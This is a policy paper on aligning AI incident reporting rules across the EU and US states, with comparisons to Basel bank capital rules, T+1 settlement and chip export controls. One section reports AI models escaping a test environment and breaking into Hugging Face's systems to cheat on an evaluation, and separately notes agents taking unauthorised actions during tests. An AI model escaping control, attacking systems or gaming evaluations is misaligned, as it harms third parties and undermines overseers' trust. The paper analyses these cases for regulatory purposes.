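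The best argument for requiring developers to report some events before any harm occurs is that they often cannot see the harm. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the developer may have the conversation in its logs but no idea what the user did next. Police or doctors may later see the victims without knowing that a model was involved. A rule that requires a report only after a confirmed injury therefore depends on information the developer often doesn't have. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would similarly require a report of any case of stolen weights, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction.

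### The OECD's common form

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as a benchmark for use across countries and industries. Its 29 criteria cover basic facts such as the date, the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, and the data, model and task involved. The framework sets no deadlines and doesn't require anyone to report. Governments can base their own forms on it so that they can compare results.

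The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm. Its list of harms is similar to the EU's, but the EU counts most of them only when they are serious. The OECD also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. Both definitions date from 2024, so the resemblance alone doesn't show which influenced the other.

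The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 provides better evidence of deliberate alignment. The European Commission (2025) wrote that incident monitoring under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". In the notice opening the consultation, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission repeats this aim and also names the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents.

That guidance covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models with systemic risk, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes. The Commission has a separate form for those models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. So although the Commission has said it wants to follow the OECD, it is unclear how far it will do so for frontier models, where a common form would be most useful to the American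 states.

### Form, trigger and deadline

Two incident reporting rules can share a form, a trigger or a deadline. With a common form, a company can write one report for both jurisdictions, and regulators can combine the reports they receive. If the trigger is the same, an event that must be reported in one place must also be reported in the other. If the deadline is the same, the reports arrive at about the same time.

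Incident reports in California and New York have the same four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's own internal use of a model. The two states also define an incident the same way but set different deadlines. New York and Illinois have the same fields, definition and deadline, with small differences such as Illinois's second recipient for reports. The EU differs from the states on all three. The EU's Code calls for nine items of information, and only the date and the description of events correspond closely to the states' four.

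A common definition of a reportable incident matters most, because a state may never learn of an event that falls outside its definition, however short the deadline. A common deadline probably matters least, since a company can report to everyone by the earliest one. Legislators in New York copied the definition but fought over the deadline.

Outside these regimes, there are often no incident reporting rules to align. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found only 27 operative provisions on incident reporting, along with 78 confirmed absences. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. The deadlines are not comparable, because most governments have added AI incidents to existing reporting channels meant for other purposes. For example, a 72-hour deadline might apply to banks that use AI in one country and to online platforms in another,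 and the company that built the model might not have to report in either.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). There were no reports of deaths or injuries. The incident was one of the most serious failures of control that a developer has disclosed, yet it is hard to say who had to be notified.

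California's SB 53 was the only state incident reporting law in force. It can apply to unreleased models, since its reporting form has a field for internal use. If OpenAI's models were above the compute threshold, its duty to report would depend on whether the event was one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

Theft of weights and loss of control count as incidents only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The models carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both acts appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But on the natural reading, harm from a catastrophic risk materialises only if there are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

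The only remaining category is deception. OpenAI could argue that leaving a test environment is different from deceiving the people who run it. The state could reply that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, which misleads the developer. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply unless this was such a test. The state would also have to show that the event demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. That seems plausible when models attack a real company on their own, but no court has interpreted the phrase.

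If the event qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour rule would have applied only if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's and Illinois's acts were not yet in force, so neither state required a report. If the same event happened next year, the same question about deception would arise in both states, because both copied California's definition. Their shorter deadlines would apply only if the answer was yes.

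In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event well because it expressly covers cyberattacks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. The company would have had to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its models were involved, and possibly send one to national authorities too.

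The Act's exemption for testing before release might remove the duty to report the break-in. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether the break-in counts as such testing, because it happened in the real world without OpenAI having planned a test there. The Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which favours reporting. The exemption would also be harder to rely on if either model was already on sale in the EU.

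It is also unclear whether a break-in is a serious incident by itself. The Code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as one, but the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, and the Act requires one of the four types of harm. Damage to Hugging Face's systems or exposure of personal data might meet this requirement if it was serious enough.

| Authority | Did OpenAI owe a report in July 2026? | Deadline if OpenAI learned all the relevant facts on day 0 |
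|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Probably under the Code, subject to the exemption for testing and the Act's definition of harm | Day 5 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only if the models' conduct counts as deception that showed increased catastrophic risk | Day 15 |
| New York's new office | No, because the act was not yet in force | Day 3 for a qualifying event from 2027 |
| Illinois's agency and attorney general | No, for the same reason | Day 3 for a qualifying event from 2027 |

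Even if the EU's duty applied, the Commission could not have enforced it that month. Its powers to demand information or recall a model started only in August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Hugging Face may have had its own duties under data protection law if the break-in exposed personal data.

### What regulators learned

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. The state's yearly summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. If the first summary includes a single incident of deception, readers may guess which incident it was, but they won't be able to confirm it.

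*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

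In the autumn, the Commission was still asking for the number of incidents, which is about the most basic fact a reporting system should provide. This doesn't prove that either company broke the law. The companies may have judged that some events fell outside the definition, or left less serious ones out of their reports. Either way, reporting had not given the Commission a full picture, and it had to use its new powers to ask.

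The public learned about the July events because the organisations involved chose to publish accounts. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers each described agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. None of the American laws would have required the institute to report them, because it isn't a frontier developer. It is also unclear whether a developer should count these as 19 incidents, ten or one. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it matters to regulators who want to know whether incidents are becoming more common.

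A duty to report also does little if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Every deadline in the table starts when the company learns something about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never face one. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those were presumably ordinary technical failures, but they show how much automated monitoring can miss.

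In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for behavior such as breaking into computer systems. An executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez warned that the cost could protect large companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might still be needed. The objection has some force, but a developer that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to monitor it.

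### One report for several authorities

From 2027, a developer could have to report the same incident to the AI Office in Brussels and four state offices, counting Illinois's attorney general separately. Sending one report to all of them would be simpler and would save time for the staff who write the reports, who are often also trying to contain the incident. Regulators would also see the same facts and could spot a weakness that affects several companies. Bommasani and colleagues urged states to work towards harmonising their rules, partly to reduce such burdens on developers.

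New York requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports. This simple method could also work between states or with the AI Office, and the authorities wouldn't have to agree on a definition of an incident. The developer would file by the earliest deadline, and each authority would decide whether its own law applied.

Secrecy is the most serious difficulty. An incident report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't yet repaired, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The state laws also limit how officials may share reports. The California and Illinois acts name their own legislatures and governors, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies as possible recipients, but don't mention foreign governments. New York can share reports more broadly, with "other governmental entities", but it exempts them from disclosure under its own public records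 law, which may not protect a copy held elsewhere.

Sending reports in stages would reduce this risk. All the authorities could receive a short first notice with no technical details, and the developer could give the root cause later to those with a reason to know it. The Code's timetable would allow this, since the root cause isn't due in the first report. Having the developer send the copies itself would also help, because the limits on sharing apply to officials.

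Companies may also worry that a report to one authority will be used against them by another. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. New York also gives some protection. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), the act creates no right for private parties to sue, and a large developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm. However, failing to report is itself a violation.

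These protections don't cover a report outside the jurisdiction where it was filed. A developer that reports an event to the AI Office as a serious incident might fear that California's attorney general will ask why it wasn't reported in California too. On a common form, the developer could state which law's definition it thinks the event meets, and authorities could agree not to treat a report under one definition as proof that the event met another.

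Over-reporting seems a smaller problem, at least for serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2025, up from 233 the year before. That is about one a day for all kinds of AI worldwide, and only some would involve frontier developers. A single office could read that many short reports. There could be far more near misses, and New York's lower standard of certainty will produce some false alarms. Regulators could ask for near misses in a monthly summary and keep the short deadlines for stolen weights, loss of control and actual harm.

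Authorities could start with the common form, which needs the least agreement, and use the OECD's criteria to define each field. They would learn more from a common trigger for stolen weights, because the developer can observe the theft itself and the Code already sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. California and Illinois would need to amend their statutes to match. New York's office might be able to act sooner under its power to require additional information, though a developer could challenge a rule that went beyond the statute's definition of a critical safety incident.

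## Bank capital rules and settlement dates

Financial regulators have matched their rules across borders for decades, with mixed results. Bank supervisors from most large economies agreed that the last of the capital rules written after the 2008 financial crisis would take effect on 1 January 2023, but by September 2026 fewer than half of their jurisdictions had finished introducing them. The EU, Britain and Switzerland have all chosen 11 October 2027 to start requiring most trades in shares and bonds to settle a day sooner, and all three are still on schedule.

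### Common standards that bind nobody

A bank's capital is, roughly, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so a country that demands more of it than its rivals puts its own banks at a disadvantage. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees minimum standards partly to limit this problem. Its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) counts 28 member jurisdictions, which together account for 90% of the world's banking assets.

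The standards are not a treaty, and they bind no bank until a member writes them into its own rules. Each member matches a text that all of them agreed, instead of copying one member's statute as New York copied California's. The main quantity they have to match is

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and €5 billion of capital. If the loans have an average risk weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets are €50 billion and its capital ratio is 10%. If the bank's own model puts the average weight at 40%, the ratio rises to 12.5%, although the bank has raised no new capital. Two countries can therefore require the same ratio and get quite different levels of safety, much as two AI regulators could if they set the same pass mark but used different tests.

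The Committee complained in 2017 of a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the final British version of the rules. Final Basel III, the package the Committee finished between 2017 and 2019, therefore includes an "output floor". Banks may still use their own models, but the floor limits how far their results can fall below the standard calculation.

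### Grades for matching the standards

In 2012 the Basel Committee began a programme to review its members' rules. *RCAP*, its description of the programme, lists three checks: whether members adopt the standards on time, whether their rules are consistent with the standards, and whether banks get consistent results from them. ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50* describes the programme as a response to calls for trust in banking oversight after the financial crisis.

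The second check produces a published grade on a four-point scale. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported that Britain got the second-best grade on the standards for stable funding and for large exposures to a single borrower. The United States had received the same grade on both in July 2023, according to riskcompliance.biz. In October 2025 the Basel Committee renamed the next grade down from "materially non-compliant" to the milder "partially non-compliant", for greater clarity according to a note on its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022).

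The Committee can't fine a member for a bad grade, so the reviews work through publicity and pressure from other supervisors. They are also slow. The round on stable funding and large exposures began in 2018 and ended with Britain's review in December 2025. Under the current timetable, reviews of how the EU and the United States have applied the new rules on risk weights are due in the second quarter of 2029.

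Checking timeliness is quicker because members report their own progress. The Basel Committee (2026) gave these figures for 30 September 2026, excluding Russia, whose data is out of date.

| Part of final Basel III | Members where it is in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustment (losses when a trading partner's credit worsens) | Nearly 70% |
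| Market risk | More than 40% |
| The whole package | 47% |

The same Committee agreed on all these parts, with the same deadline and reviews. Credit rules mostly affect lending, much of which is domestic, whereas market-risk rules affect trading, which a bank can easily do from another country. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the market-risk rules are also harder to apply.

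### How the package lost its common date

The market-risk rules set the capital a bank must hold against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives it trades. The Committee adopted a first version in January 2016, found technical problems, and finished a revised version in January 2019. Members agreed to apply it from 1 January 2022, then postponed that date by a year because of the Covid pandemic.

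The EU missed that date too, but it passed a law that would have applied the rules from 1 January 2025. The law also let the European Commission postpone them by up to two years, or soften them for up to three, if other jurisdictions departed from the standard. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes how the Commission used these powers. By June 2024, Canada and Japan had applied the rules, but the United States had not, and had not said clearly when or how it would.

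| Announced | What moved | Old start | New start | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | EU market-risk rules | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | A level playing field, given delays abroad and above all in the United States |
| 17 January 2025 | Britain's whole package | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would adopt it; competitiveness and growth |
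| 12 June 2025 | EU market-risk rules | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Further delays in other major jurisdictions |
| 15 July 2025 | Britain's rules on banks' own market-risk models | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Continued uncertainty over timing elsewhere |

These cases are much better evidence of deliberate alignment than the unnamed sources who linked Britain's AI bill to Washington, because the regulators gave their reasons in official documents. The British statements refer only to "other" jurisdictions, but IFR (2025), a financial news service, reported that the July postponement was a response to the American delay. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) covers the draft law that the British government needed for the postponement. The regulator argued that going first would add operational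 burdens and complexity for British institutions.

The United States still has no final rules. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes how American regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal in March 2026 and issued three new ones. The Commission noted that these departed from the international standard and gave no start date. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year. If she is right, the EU's market-risk rules and most of Britain's package will start within weeks of the American vote, which the EU and Britain had both been waiting for.

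### The EU kept its last date and softened the rules

As a useful safeguard, the EU's law let the Commission postpone the rules for only two years in total. The Commission used both years, so the rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027 whatever the United States does. This limit works much like a fixed final date in an AI law, which would limit how long a government could wait for its partners.

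The safeguard limited the delay but did not stop the Commission from relaxing the rules. On 4 June 2026 the Commission used its other power to adopt relief that would last until the end of 2029, subject to objections from Parliament or the member states. Among other things, a bank whose capital requirement rises under the new rules could apply a multiplier to offset the increase. For example, if its requirement rose from €1 billion to €1.25 billion, a multiplier of 0.8 would bring it back to €1 billion. The EU can therefore meet its date while some banks hold no more capital against trading than before.

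Britain and the EU are also softening the same test, which shows that regulators can align exceptions as well as rules. To use its own models, a bank is supposed to show that they track the profits and losses of each trading desk. The Commission wants the results to have no effect on capital requirements for three years, and points out that other jurisdictions have done the same, at least temporarily. In June 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed extending its monitoring period for the test from one year to three, as part of changes meant to support international alignment.

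Waiting also made the rules harder to apply. Banks need a lot of price data to model a risk, and the Commission had expected outside firms to sell it to them. Few countries had adopted the rules, so few such data services existed, and banks faced higher capital requirements than planned. The Commission then cited this as a reason for relief.

Supporters of the delays can reply that strict rules in Europe alone might have moved trading to American banks without making the financial system safer. This concern is reasonable for London, where many international banks trade. But Canada and Japan went ahead without the United States, so the jurisdictions that delayed had a choice.

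### Three jurisdictions choose one date

When a share is sold on an exchange, the buyer usually receives the share and the seller receives the money a day or two later. This is called settlement, and traders label it T+2 if it happens two business days after the trade and T+1 if it happens one business day after. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Argentina moved to T+1 in May 2024, according to *About T+1 settlement* by the FCA, Britain's markets regulator.

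Europe stayed on T+2, and the mismatch began to cost its investment funds money. When a European exchange-traded fund buys American shares for a new investor, it has to pay after one business day but receives the investor's money after two, so it usually has to cover the gap for one day. If it trades on a Thursday, it pays on Friday and receives the money on Monday, which makes the gap three days. Fund companies reported less trading on Thursdays after the American move.

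ESMA (2024), the EU's securities regulator, tried to measure the effect. It compared the 100 largest European exchange-traded funds invested in American shares with the 50 largest invested in EU shares. For each fund, it calculated

|P − N| ÷ N,

where P is the price of one fund share and N is the value of the assets behind it. Traders normally keep the two close together, so a wider gap suggests a less liquid fund. Between the first and third quarters of 2024, the average gap grew by 33% for the funds with American shares and by 18% for the others. The difference fits the funds' complaints, but ESMA had only a few months of data after the change and treated the result cautiously.

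ESMA proposed 11 October 2027 largely by ruling out other dates. Firms needed at least 31 months to prepare. They wanted to avoid January, the busy season for company events from May to July, the last two months of the year, and the end of any quarter. Respondents to a poll at ESMA's public hearing favoured the last quarter of 2027, and the second Monday in October was the first suitable date.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) made the date legally binding and cited the cost of misalignment with other markets. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had committed in February 2025 to legislate for the same date. According to UBS, Switzerland needs no new law because its exchanges and settlement systems can change their own rulebooks.

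Britain confirmed the exact day of its T+1 transition only after ESMA had proposed it, and an earlier British report had recommended considering alignment with the EU. Andrew Douglas, chair of the British taskforce's technical group, nevertheless said Britain and the EU had "independently reached the same conclusion on date", as quoted in Global Trading's *UK confirms EU T+1 transition alignment*. Both may well have ruled out the same months. The Swiss were more open about synchronising their transition with others. PostTrade 360's *Switzerland pushes for T+1 transition in October 2027* reports that their recommendation assumed the EU and Britain would move together.

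In March 2026 the three taskforces published a joint plan for testing their systems, described in Crowdfund Insider's *EU, UK, Switzerland Roll Out Unified Testing Framework* (2026). By October, ESMA's *One year to go for T+1 settlement* called the EU's regulatory framework complete, and Jakubowski's *UK and Europe enter final year before T+1 settlement transition* (2026) reported that industry leaders were urging firms to speed up their testing. Some firms may still be late. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* (2026) cites Bank of England minutes that mention uneven preparation and unresolved problems with securities lending and tax.

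### Why the settlement date is easier to keep

If Britain stayed on T+2 after the EU had moved to T+1, funds on both sides would have to cover gaps between payments. British firms would bear costs from their government's delay and gain no customers from it, which makes settlement dates a coordination problem. Capital rules reward free-riding, because a country that lags can make trading cheaper for its banks while other countries share the losses if one of those banks fails.

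T+1 is also worth having even if nobody else adopts it. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades until they settle, hold deposits called margin in case a trader defaults. In ESMA's simulations, T+1 cut margin by 42%, or about €2.4 billion on a typical day. ESMA roughly estimates that the change would cost custodians and similar firms €1.6 billion to €5.3 billion, but part of that would pay for automation they need anyway.

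Settlement is also easier to check. A trade either settles the next day or it doesn't, whereas a regulator can keep a capital rule's name and start date but weaken it with a multiplier that few people outside banking will notice. The EU's T+1 law does exempt certain loans and repurchases of securities, although ESMA had seen no need for this.

### Lessons for rules on AI developers

Incident reporting rules are more like settlement dates than bank capital rules, because a country that delays them saves developers little and loses information about accidents. Expensive testing duties and powers to block releases are more like the capital rules for market risk. Governments should expect to wait for one another before applying these measures. A legal limit on postponement will help only if governments also limit how far officials can soften the rules in the meantime.

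The output floor might also be useful for AI. A regulator could let developers keep their own capability thresholds, as banks keep their own risk models, but require safeguards whenever an AI model fails an agreed common test, even if it passes the developer's own test. AI regulators could also borrow the published grades, but a seven-year round of reviews would be too slow when new AI models appear every few months.

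AI auditing likely faces a shortage similar to the shortage of price data. Independent auditors will probably remain scarce until laws require developers to hire them, so a government that waits for enough auditors before requiring audits could wait a long time.

Other parts of the banking system would be much harder to reproduce for AI. Bank supervisors have decades of experience and confidential access to the firms they oversee, and in Britain they can write many of the detailed rules themselves. Most AI regulators are new and small, and Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on developers' cooperation. Bank supervisors created their peer reviews in response to a crisis that damaged many of their economies at once, and AI regulators have not shared a comparable disaster. Even with these advantages, the Basel Committee could not keep its members to one date once the United States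 fell behind.

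## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States usually moved first on export controls and then had to persuade its allies to follow, because a ban on selling chipmaking machines to China achieves little if Dutch or Japanese companies can sell them instead. The obvious forum for agreeing on a common list, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, which can veto any addition. Since 2023, governments have therefore matched one another's controls through their own laws, partly by choice and partly under American pressure.

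### A common list that Russia can block

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum of 42 countries, founded in 1996, that maintains lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It isn't a treaty, so listing an item has no legal effect in a member country until that country writes it into its own law. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* traces the arrangement to the end of the Cold War, when it replaced CoCom, through which Western allies had restricted exports to the communist bloc. Russia was a founding member of the arrangement.

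Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement make all decisions by consensus and keep their deliberations strictly confidential, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that they hold one plenary meeting a year and can need up to three years to add a new technology to the control lists. They have no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's vote.

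After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its ability to block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement became a serious obstacle. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that by May 2024, EU ministers wanted a way to adopt controls that members had agreed on in substance but that Russia was blocking. Delays also arose because experts found it hard to define which quantum computing equipment to control. The Arrangement has still adopted some controls, and one of its plenary statements lists new ones on technology for making the metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. National governments had to introduce controls on some of the printers themselves.

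By adding national controls on top of the existing Wassenaar list, governments avoided two problems with leaving the Wassenaar Arrangement and founding a new body without Russia. CSIS points out that many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists, and that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow similar lists without being members. European governments also worried that China would see a new body as directed against it.

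### The Netherlands and Japan follow the American rules

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export-control office, also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China. It extended its licensing rules to more foreign-made goods going to any of 28 Chinese organisations already on an American blacklist.

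The Netherlands mattered most among the allies because of ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML has never shipped China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The dispute is mostly about older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), because the more capable ones can still help a factory make advanced chips.

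Dutch ministers announced export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment on 8 March 2023, published them on 30 June and brought them into force on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) calls them "much anticipated" because the Netherlands and Japan had already agreed to new restrictions on sales to China. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023.

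The Netherlands could impose its own export controls without a Wassenaar decision or a new EU law. Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* explains that Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The comparison below uses the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) for the American rules and Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* for the Dutch ones.

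| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2022 | 1 September 2023 |
| Goods | Advanced computing chips, and equipment essential for making advanced chips | Certain advanced chipmaking equipment |
| Destinations | China, and later Macau | All countries outside the EU |
| What triggers the duty | The type of item, but also the buyer and the intended use | The type of equipment |
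| Support for factories in China | Americans need a licence for some kinds | ASML went on servicing machines there |

The American and Dutch governments aligned the general aim of their controls and some of the equipment covered, but little of the legal design. The Dutch rules came nearly eleven months after the American ones, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy machines.

Servicing was the most important gap. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), by the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that wants stricter controls, states that China has imported hundreds of DUV immersion machines from the Netherlands and that they need constant servicing by ASML. Banning servicing could gradually put those machines out of use, which a ban on new sales would not do.

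The EU's single market creates another gap. A Dutch company needs no licence to send a machine to another EU country. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, complained that goods controlled in one member state could be exported from another with weaker controls. This is probably a bigger problem for small components than for ASML's machines, which are easy to track.

The Netherlands widened its controls on 7 September 2024. The Jordan Times reported that the change covered two more DUV models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, and that ASML called it a technical change with no expected effect on its finances. According to CSIS, the United States had expanded its own controls a day earlier and Japan did so a day later, which strongly suggests that the three governments coordinated their timing.

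### How the 2024 licence exception rewards matching controls

The American rule of 6 September 2024 covered quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, 3D printers for metal parts, and the technology for a new type of transistor. In its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), officials acknowledged that "the relevant multilateral regime" had not adopted these controls. They created a reward for countries that adopted them anyway, called License Exception Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. It works as follows:

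1. The United States requires a licence to export a listed item to anywhere in the world, including to allies.
2. Another country controls the same item under its own law, using "equivalent technical parameters". A printer or quantum component that needs a licence under one law should then need one under the other.
3. The Bureau adds that country to a public table, next to the item in question.
4. Companies can then send the item to that country without an American licence, and can pass it on to other countries listed for the same item.

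Countries qualify for the American licence exception item by item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), listed Italy and Britain for metal 3D printers, but France and Australia for only part of one entry on quantum components. In the updated table, Finland qualifies for the printers from 17 September and Norway from 1 November. In October, an American company therefore still needed a licence to send a printer to Norway but not to Finland.

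Without the exception, the chance of getting a licence depends on the destination.

| Destination | Licence needed? | How officials treat the application |
|---|---|---|
| Country listed for the item | No | None needed |
| Other close partners | Yes | They presume approval |
| Countries of concern, including China and Russia | Yes | They presume denial |
| Everywhere else | Yes | Case by case |

For a close partner, the reward is thus mainly less paperwork and delay, since officials would probably have approved the exports anyway. It also relieves a burden that the United States imposed in the same rule. The equivalence clauses in American AI laws similarly spare companies duplicate work, but under the export rule a foreign government has to act before any company benefits.

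The timing suggests the reward did not cause most of the matching. According to CSIS's timeline, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia tightened their controls between February and August 2024, before the American rule appeared. Finland's new export control act took effect nine days after the rule, too soon to have been a response. The Bureau had held long discussions with its partners, so some may have known a reward was coming. But the reasons they gave were mostly about the failure of the common list. Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and Norway argued that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt the same ones.

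The exception is probably more useful for keeping trade open among countries that already agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presents it as a way both to strengthen controls and to foster innovation among those countries. A new country can join by changing its own law, without a vote by existing members, so Russia cannot veto its entry. By late 2024, CSIS counted eleven eligible countries, apparently leaving out Canada, which was also in the table.

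The United States alone decides whether another country's controls are equivalent. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, had asked for a more balanced arrangement in Senate testimony in February 2023. His *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* called for a smaller group of like-minded countries to coordinate controls in a new regime.

### Washington changes its chip policy

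Partners that matched American rules then had to follow a policy that kept changing. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* found, however, that officials had stopped enforcing it but had not formally removed it from the regulations. A foreign government that copied the published text would have adopted a rule that the United States no longer enforced.

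The administration also relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. Officials now consider exports to China case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. One caps the total processing power a company can export under the policy at 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there.

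The Dutch government could reasonably ask why it should also stop ASML from selling older machines to China while the United States considers export licences for powerful American chips. A decent answer is that a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine can help China make its own chips for many years. Even so, partners are likely to find the security argument less convincing when American companies appear to get the exceptions.

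Congress is now trying to make both policies stricter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would require companies to track advanced chips after export. The third, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment and would force allies to choose between matching American controls and having the United States apply them.

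### The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would have American officials start negotiating with allied supplier countries immediately. Within 150 days of enactment, they would have to certify for each country either that it had adopted controls with the same practical effect as those in the bill, or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm American security. In the second case, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports. This provision resembles a trigger clause, except that it takes effect when another country fails to adopt matching controls.

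Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Even then, the Dutch parliament and companies would have to move much faster than in 2023, when the Dutch controls took effect 329 days after the American rules they followed and 177 days after the Dutch government announced them.

The bill's terms for allies are also rather one-sided. If a country adopts matching controls after the deadline, the Commerce Department "may" lift the American ones. If the country then weakens its controls, the department "shall" reimpose the American ones within 60 days. An ally that matches late therefore risks being subject to both its own controls and the American ones.

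The bill would base American jurisdiction on the use of American technology. It would cover foreign-made goods that have any American content, were made with American software, or contain chips presumed to depend on American technology. Few advanced machines would fall outside that definition. A machine assembled in the Netherlands from mostly European parts could fall under American law because of one component.

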